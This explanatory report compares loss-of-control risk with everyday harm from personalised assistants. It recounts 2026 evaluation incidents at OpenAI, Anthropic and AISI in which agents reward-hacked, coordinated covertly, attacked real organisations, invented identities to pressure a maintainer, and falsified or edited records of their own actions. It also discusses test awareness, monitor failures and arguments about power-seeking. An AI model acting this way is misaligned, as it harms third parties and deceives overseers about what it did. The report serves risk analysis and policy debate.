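# Loss of control or everyday harm from personalised assistants: which AI risks deserve priority

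## What are the two risks, and how did they come to be set against each other?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which to tackle first. Some fear that advanced systems will escape human control and cause deaths on a vast scale. Others point to the harm that chatbots already do to people who talk to them every day. Both worries concern the same industry and often the same products, but the two groups have often treated each other as rivals.

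An invented case illustrates the everyday worry. A man loses his job and starts talking to an assistant each evening about a business he wants to open. It keeps notes on him, so by the second month its replies mention the business by name and the doubts of his sister, whom he has described as jealous. He keeps asking whether the plan is sound, and its answers are always more encouraging than the evidence justifies. By the sixth month he has invested his savings and stopped taking his sister's calls, though no single reply was outrageous and the product never malfunctioned.

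The other worry, loss of control, can now be illustrated with real cases instead of hypothetical ones. Companies now build agents, AI systems that carry out chains of actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

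### The terms

The man in the first case was using a personalised assistant, which is a chatbot or agent that adapts to one user through memory, a stored profile or access to the user's accounts. The term also covers companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners. An assistant's memory is usually stored outside the model. The software saves notes or old transcripts after a conversation, then adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads before a later reply. A remark about a jealous sister can therefore affect an answer months later. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026) summarises a 2024 paper by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and their co-authors, which uses a narrower definition. Its "advanced AI assistants" plan and execute actions on a user's behalf, though its list of risks also includes emotional dependence and undue trust.

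Much of an assistant's manner comes from preference training, which trains a model to give answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. In the common version, raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those picks, then adjust the assistant until its answers score well with the second model. The answers people rate highly are not always true or good for them. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

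Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives a well-known example from a racing game. The developers rewarded an agent for collecting points, assuming that an agent that scored well would also win. The agent went round in circles collecting points and ignored the finish line.

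Misalignment is the general term for an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intend. Developers and users can want different things, so a companion chatbot that keeps people talking for hours may do exactly what its developer wants and still work against its user. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to the word because it suggests two well-defined things that ought to line up, whereas people's goals conflict and may differ from their interests. They also object that it can serve as a euphemism, for instance when a biased system damages someone's job prospects or credit score.

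Three further terms describe the graver worry, and they are easy to confuse. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes without a human directing it to. Loss of control is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and then stops when an engineer shuts it down has gone rogue, but nobody has lost control of it in any lasting way. Loss of control could also do serious harm and still fall far short of extinction. Official definitions of loss of control differ in how much they include, which is one reason two people can disagree about whether the same incident qualifies.

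Everyday harm is harm that deployed AI systems do in ordinary use, such as fraud, lost jobs, and biased decisions about hiring and credit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes scams and fraud with AI-generated content as well documented, but adds that systematic data on how common and severe such harms are remain limited. The comparison here centres on personalised assistants and their users because the firms that sell the assistants also build the agents that people fear losing control of.

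### Ethics and safety

The dispute grew up between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) says that both want AI to turn out well for society but differ in emphasis. AI ethics deals mostly with problems of present technology, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and AI's energy use, while AI safety deals mostly with what happens once AI can compete with humanity for control. Häggström, a mathematician who places his own work mainly on the safety side, recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just gone to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said that a few months earlier he had thought the two names meant nearly the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

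Safety and ethics researchers share an aim but argue heatedly, and Bristow and colleagues suggest that the root is arguably a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers put the chance of that happening in the foreseeable future close to zero. This disagreement leads to others, because if the risk is that unlikely, money spent on it looks wasted and people who talk about it look insincere.

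Safety and ethics researchers also differ in their values and training. Safety researchers lean towards utilitarian thinking, which counts everyone's welfare equally, including that of future generations, and they tend to seek technical solutions. Ethics researchers give more weight to people who are already the most disadvantaged, and they draw on critical theory and the social study of technology. They complain that safety researchers dismiss their expertise, and some have suffered professionally for raising concerns about algorithmic harm. Safety researchers complain that they get ridicule instead of arguments.

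Bristow and colleagues describe the two camps to argue that they are a caricature. Many people fit neither, and the two sides agree on much, including that technology companies do not usually take responsibility seriously and that governments need strong rules for AI.

### The statement of May 2023

Two open letters brought the argument to a wider public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the chief executives of the major AI companies.

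Objections came quickly. Some people doubted that the threat was plausible. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" (quoted by Häggström). Others questioned the motives behind the statement. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson saw it as an attempt to interfere with regulation while the European Union was writing its AI law. Ryan Calo, a law professor, replied that if AI endangered humanity, it did so by speeding up inequality, degrading information and using up natural resources. Many critics also made what is now called the distraction argument, that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from everyday harm.

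Any of these objections could be right even if the others are wrong, because whether a company's warning is selfish or sincere does not determine whether the danger is real.

### The resignation of September 2026

The dispute resumed in the second week of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, 27, publicly resigned after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, rather than fake. Researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and Coxon thought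 that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time serving staff agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), answered that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally estimated the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, also speaking for himself, wrote that concern rises with seniority, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). In *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that Coxon's first post had 159 million views and that Hubinger had been posting such warnings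 for years to a much smaller audience.

All this is good evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, made roughly this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). He defended Coxon against personal smears and valued the account of how laboratory staff think, but he told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and argued that the constant focus on it had made AI's real harms worse.

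Within days Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX had joined the calls for a slowdown, and critics revived the objections of 2023. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing at the time. She wrote that such talk is convenient for the executives, whatever they believe. She also suggested that the alarm might be hype to attract investors, though this fits less well with the fall in AI shares that she mentions in the same piece. In October Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who had also criticised the 2023 letters, told Democracy Now! in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends the rules to suit itself. In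 her account, company leaders advertise faulty systems as all-powerful and lobby to regulate themselves so that existing law will not hold them liable.

The debate did not simply return to its old camps, though. Futrelle (2026) took the opposite view to Lennard in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in a left-wing magazine on the same day. He compared the summer's reports of escaped agents to the first cockroach found in a flat, which is rarely the only one, and called for aggressive regulation. In Congress, Bernie Sanders on the left had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the Republican Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into one of the incidents.

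### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers often call everyday harm the near-term risk and loss of control the long-term one, but both labels are now out of date. Häggström notes that in 2020 the most ambitious analysis available, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, with a very wide spread. By mid-2024, many estimates had shrunk to single-digit years. He proposes dropping the term "long-term" because it is confusing to apply it to something leading experts think may happen this decade. Hubinger's figure also refers to the next ten years. These forecasts may be wrong, but people who fear loss of control are mostly not thinking of a distant future.

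The label "near-term" is also misleading, because the harms it describes can last a long time. Bias and discrimination began before the present wave of AI and, as Bristow and colleagues note, will be around for the foreseeable future. Dependence on an assistant could also build up over much of a person's life. The labels carry a judgement too, since "near-term" can make people who use it for their own concerns sound short-sighted, while "long-term" makes its users sound far-sighted.

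### Four questions about priority

People arguing over which risk matters more tend to switch between separate questions: which is more likely, which is worse, which is more urgent, and which the same extra effort would reduce more. Someone can answer "everyday harm" to some of these and "loss of control" to others without contradiction.

Comparing the two risks by likelihood does little to settle which deserves priority. Some everyday harm has already happened, so its probability is 100 per cent, and what remains uncertain is how many people it affects and how badly. Loss of control may not happen at all. A ranking by likelihood would therefore always put everyday harm first, just as it would put colds ahead of pandemics.

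Loss of control is the graver worry because of how severe the outcome could be. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called the prospect of AI replacing humans as the leading intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". In the same sentence, which Häggström quotes, Hinton said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need an urgent response. He could consistently rank one risk as worse and still treat the other as urgent. How much worse extinction is than widespread lesser harm depends partly on values, such as whether future generations count and whether harm to people who are already badly off counts extra. Expected harm combines probability and severity by multiplying the probability of an outcome by how bad it would be.

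Brookings argued in July 2025 that policymakers should devote most of their effort to more urgent harms, because AI firms were not close to building a system that could threaten humanity and plenty of time remained. Fourteen months later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the risk in racing towards models that build improved versions of themselves, and he favoured binding rules on the pace. The argument can no longer assume that there is plenty of time. Even a correct forecast that the danger was distant would not have settled the matter, because a danger ten years away is urgent if the defence against it takes ten years to build.

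The last question is what extra work would achieve. One more researcher may make little difference to a grave problem if nobody knows what to try, but may make immediate progress on a smaller one with a known fix. Neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem receives relative to its size, matters because the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest improvements. Some work may also help with both risks. Brookings, though it insisted on the urgent harms, thought that research on the misalignment of today's models might yield clues to existential misalignment.

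## What have AI systems done against their operators' wishes so far?

Until 2026, most of the evidence that AI systems might act against their operators' wishes came from experiments designed to bring out such behaviour. Critics could reply that the scenarios invited misconduct. Evidence that was harder to dismiss came within two weeks that summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents under test had targeted real people and organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

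All of this happened in the same kind of test. A tester gives an agent a hacking exercise, typically to break into a practice system and bring back a hidden piece of text called a flag. Testers turn off some of the public version's safeguards to find out how much harm the model could do at most. The agents had been told to hack something, but their instructions did not name the people and companies they ended up attacking.

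### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of this.

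The agents were trying to cheat on the exercises. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those had no valid solution. Agents stuck on these exercises worked out within hours how to produce the flags without doing the work. They then wrongly reasoned that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained a flag and reject a cheat, so they looked for information about the scorer. That search led them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face's servers did not raise the agents' scores.

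OpenAI's agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The company was slow to notice. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

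OpenAI attributes the incident partly to the models' behaviour and partly to missing safeguards. The models habitually engaged in reward hacking, rarely gave up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another. Training had also reinforced complex cheating, which increased during a run that fed into the main model. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These findings are a reason not to treat the incident as a forecast of what the public product will do, but they are the company's own estimates, made once it knew what to look for.

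OpenAI nonetheless called the incident a "warning shot", meaning that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get round technical controls, work together through unapproved channels, and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The company also paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. Those delays are expensive, so the warning was probably not just advertising.

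Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices checking part of this account. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The notes show agents recognising that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joining because it might help the group's cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a deadline. Some agents refused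 to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The reviewers also found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples they saw were small trials. In a summary under the same title, one of the reviewers, Greenblatt (2026), says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, because they were trying to fool the scorer. This is only slightly reassuring, since a record falsified to fool a scorer is still false when a person reads it.

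OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says that every important removal was mentioned. The reviewers had no access to the main model and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. The review's scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, which is probably the most important question for predicting the next incident.

### Anthropic's agents and the outside companies

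OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others of similar severity. An outside firm had built the tests, and a mistake in the set-up left them connected to the internet, although Anthropic's instructions told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models had not broken out of anything, though ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) described them as having escaped.

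Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security firms that deliberately install new code to inspect it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

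In July Anthropic judged all this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told something untrue and had acted on it, arguably reasonably. By September Anthropic had withdrawn that judgment, because its researchers had tested the explanation and found that it did not fit Mythos 5 well.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received from outside systems during the incident, one at a time. The fresh copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly read the evidence that way about 1 per cent of the time during the incident. The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per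 cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from taking the original route.

Anthropic now describes two faults, biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue) and recklessness. A further experiment suggests how these faults might arise. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were part of the exercise, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays, but when they gave the same reminder three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40 per cent. A few steps of the model's own activity were enough to weaken the reminder's effect.

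In July, Anthropic pointed out that its most recent model was the one that stopped when it recognised a real target, which suggested that newer models might behave better. But that model kept attacking in most of the September replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Some outside observers still mainly blame the faulty set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one supplier had built all the tests. The set-up explains how the agents got on to the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 went on attacking a company it had recognised as real. Opus 4.7 had assumed the company was part of the exercise and almost never checked. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so its fault looks more like carelessness than indifference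 to the rules.

### The British test

Unlike in both of these cases, AISI's testers gave the agents internet access on purpose. They also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

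In the most serious sequence of actions, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour. They found no real-world harm from it.

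Most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained effort by one agent, so they should not be counted as independent events, and the rate of 10 runs in 122 cannot be applied to other settings. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet to manipulate people, because AISI had not thought this necessary. AISI is also unsure when, or whether, the agent recognised that the people were real. However, the agent behaved this way in some runs even when it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI adds that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

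This is also the clearest case of an agent deceiving people. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own incidents, and the agents at OpenAI were mostly trying to fool a scorer.

Experts disagreed about what to make of it. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that talk of an AI going rogue hides the human decisions that made the incident possible, and that people who deliberately equip agents to do harm are the more immediate danger. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was struck that similar behaviour had appeared at several developers. He said these companies have billions of dollars at stake in making their models behave well, "and they still can't do it". CGI notes that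 Meta, too, disclosed in August that one of its models had got into an outside company's systems during a test.

Mitchell is right that people supplied the goal, the tools and the opening, but an instruction to break into a practice network is not an instruction to invent people and pressure a stranger. The agents chose those steps, and at OpenAI many did so after writing that the attack was outside their task. That is enough to meet the ordinary definition of a rogue AI, even if each of these incidents began with a human mistake.

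### Reports from ordinary use

Customers cannot buy these models in the configurations that misbehaved. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried to count cases of milder disobedience outside testing.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for posts in which people shared a screenshot of an AI system misbehaving or a link to the conversation. They scored each case out of nine, kept those that reached five, and removed duplicates. From 183,420 transcripts collected between October 2025 and March 2026, they found 698 incidents. In some of them, coding agents bypassed a block on deleting files and destroyed important ones. None of the incidents was catastrophic. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit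 of misaligned goals, but they also counted cases in which an agent did something its user did not intend without hiding it.

The centre has since turned the project into a standing Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds. The observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 cases for the year by late August.

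These numbers are good evidence that agents disobey users outside laboratories. Shared links are especially useful because users cannot doctor them the way they can doctor screenshots. The reports also avoid a weakness of formal tests, since nobody set up the situations to see what the agent would do.

We can't tell from these reports how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble. The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the original study, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject does not explain the whole increase, but growth in the number of people running agents might. OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures in July, which may have contributed to that month's jump by making users who had read about rogue agents more willing to post about their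 own.

The total could be too high or too low. An annoyed user can mistake a malfunction for defiance. But a case enters the database only if somebody notices it, thinks it significant and posts about it on X, so the database would miss an agent that successfully hid its actions. The observatory believes that it undercounts. Most of this year's reports came from software developers using AI at work, so they are weak evidence about companion chatbots. The observatory's name also overstates most of its cases, because a user who has caught an agent deleting files can usually still stop it.

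### Newer models and the problem of test awareness

Unlike user reports, tests can measure how often AI systems act against their operators' wishes, and the latest results look much better. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In a test environment with deliberately weakened barriers, it used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

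The same article reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In its own test, AISI found that a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere, so it matters whether the model suspects it is being tested. A model that behaves well when its notes mention a possible test may behave equally well when it doesn't suspect one, but its score cannot show whether it would.

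The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. On the real internet they might have held back, or they might have mistaken it for a simulation as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is therefore cautious about generalising from the result.

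So the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is real progress on that test but weaker evidence of progress elsewhere. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not detected the degree of misalignment in Mythos 5 that the incident revealed. Monitoring may not catch what such checks miss. The company tested a new monitor, which reads a model's notes for signs of sabotage or severe recklessness, on the transcripts of the incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated also misled the monitor.

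### Did the agents seek power, and could people stop them?

The incidents of 2026 show that agents can act without authorisation, continue for days, and choose victims that no human pointed them to. It is less clear whether they also had aims of their own. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of its incidents. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI took a more pessimistic view of the Hugging Face attack. UNECA's *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026) reports the panel's concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

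The two assessments concern different incidents, and the OpenAI case looks stranger. Some agents stopped working on their own exercise and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Some ran experiments for the others that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. An agent that only wanted a high score for itself would not have done that. Still, METR traced most of the shared work back to cheating the scorer, and the agents gathered access to help them do so. None of this is evidence that they wanted power for its own sake. People who fear loss of control would add that their argument never depended on such a desire, since access is useful for almost any goal, though whether that leads to catastrophe is a separate question.

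None of the agents showed that they could resist being shut down for long. AISI ended its runs within an hour of discovering the problem, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Anthropic did not see Claude try to copy itself out of the test. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades such events on a scale from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control, and everything on the public record so far seems to belong at the lower end.

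Partial measures worked less well than switching the agents off. OpenAI erased its agents' messages when it rebuilt the internal service they had been misusing, but agents had a new message board running the same day. Operators were also slow to notice problems, which delayed stopping them. OpenAI took eleven days from the launch of the new message board to notice that something was wrong, and Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August.

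## How likely is it that loss of control ends in catastrophe?

None of the agents that misbehaved in 2026 stayed beyond human control for long. A catastrophe would require systems that could stay beyond it, and people who fear one argue that companies may end up building such systems. Their argument does not depend on an AI hating anyone.

### The argument, step by step

The argument that loss of control could end in catastrophe starts from the difficulty of telling an AI system exactly what to aim for. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Developers also do not write goals into current models. They train a model until it scores well on some measure, and they cannot easily inspect whatever goals it has learned.

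An AI with almost any goal would have a reason to stay running, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged. It cannot finish its task after someone switches it off, and it will no longer pursue its goal if someone rewrites it. Money, computing power and access make most tasks easier. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

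This matters little while people can see what a system is doing and stop it. The worry is that AI systems will become too capable for people to oversee. Swoboda and colleagues describe a fast version, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1965, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design, getting better at doing so each time, until it is far more intelligent than people. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes a similar case that does not depend on such a rapid increase in intelligence.

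At that point a mistake may be impossible to correct. People would notice that the system was not doing what they meant and try to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would have a reason to prevent them. Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread and isn't cleverer than the people cleaning it up. He adds that a misaligned system might behave well long after release because open resistance was not yet worth the risk of being caught.

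The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from having a reason to seek power to acting on it. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what would be useful to a system, and training may produce systems that never pursue it. Carlsmith himself thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. A system that only works on short tasks also has little to gain from power it could use later. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims. This distinction helps in interpreting the 2026 incidents, which are good evidence that models can be misaligned but much weaker evidence that they seek power.

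### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith broke the argument into six steps, and estimated the probability that each would happen by 2070 given that the earlier ones had happened. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

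| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far | Total if this step were certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
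| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The total is about 5 per cent, and much of the doubt comes from the two steps at 40 per cent. One of these is the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. The total would rise to almost 13 per cent if Carlsmith were certain of this, and fall to 1.3 per cent if he put the chance at only 10 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on the other five steps and still reach totals that differ by a factor of ten. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the total ran from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on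 his mood.

Multiplying probabilities across many steps tends to produce low estimates. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the product, and even six steps at 90 per cent each give only 53 per cent. Carlsmith checked for this by recasting the argument in three steps and again got about 5 per cent, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also suggested adding a percentage point or two because catastrophe could happen without one of the steps.

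He also had doubts in the other direction. This was a very specific picture of the future, and such pictures usually turn out wrong. The people he discussed the subject with most were his friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom already worried about AI.

In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10 per cent. His note on the change gives no new figures for the separate steps, so a reader can't tell which of them he had changed.

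### What has changed since

The first two steps look much closer to settled than they did in 2021. Companies build agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and they have commercial reasons to build better ones. One could still dispute whether today's agents understand power in the sense Carlsmith meant. If both steps were certain and his other estimates stayed the same, his total would be 9.9 per cent.

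Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems would probably change, though. He chose that figure partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress, but very capable agents have arrived in about five. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless a system was actively deceiving its testers, but Anthropic's checks failed to show how misaligned Mythos 5 was.

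No rogue AI has come close to causing a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. One of his main reasons for thinking it might never happen was that smaller failures would come first and people would respond to them. The 2026 incidents are such failures, so how well people respond to them is evidence for or against his reasoning. OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic released its next models in November.

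We can learn less from the year's events about whether heavy damage would escalate into a permanent loss of human power. Testers shut down the agents they caught, but an agent that had prepared for a shutdown could be harder to stop. Whether such a loss would be an existential catastrophe depends mostly on values, so no incident could settle it.

### What experts say now

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a large forecasting panel that repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on short-range predictions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, only weeks before the July disclosures, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population died within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers.

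If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. In that faster scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI.

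These estimates could include catastrophes without loss of control, such as a war fought with AI weapons or a plague that a terrorist designed with AI, and they exclude a takeover in which few people died, so they don't measure the probability of loss of control. Combining the figures into a single number would require a probability for each speed of progress.

LEAP's attempt to measure the likely speed shows how easily such results can be misreported. It asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a probability, but changed the wording after a reader objected that the experts had not been asked for one, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

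The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) were far from agreement. About half the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

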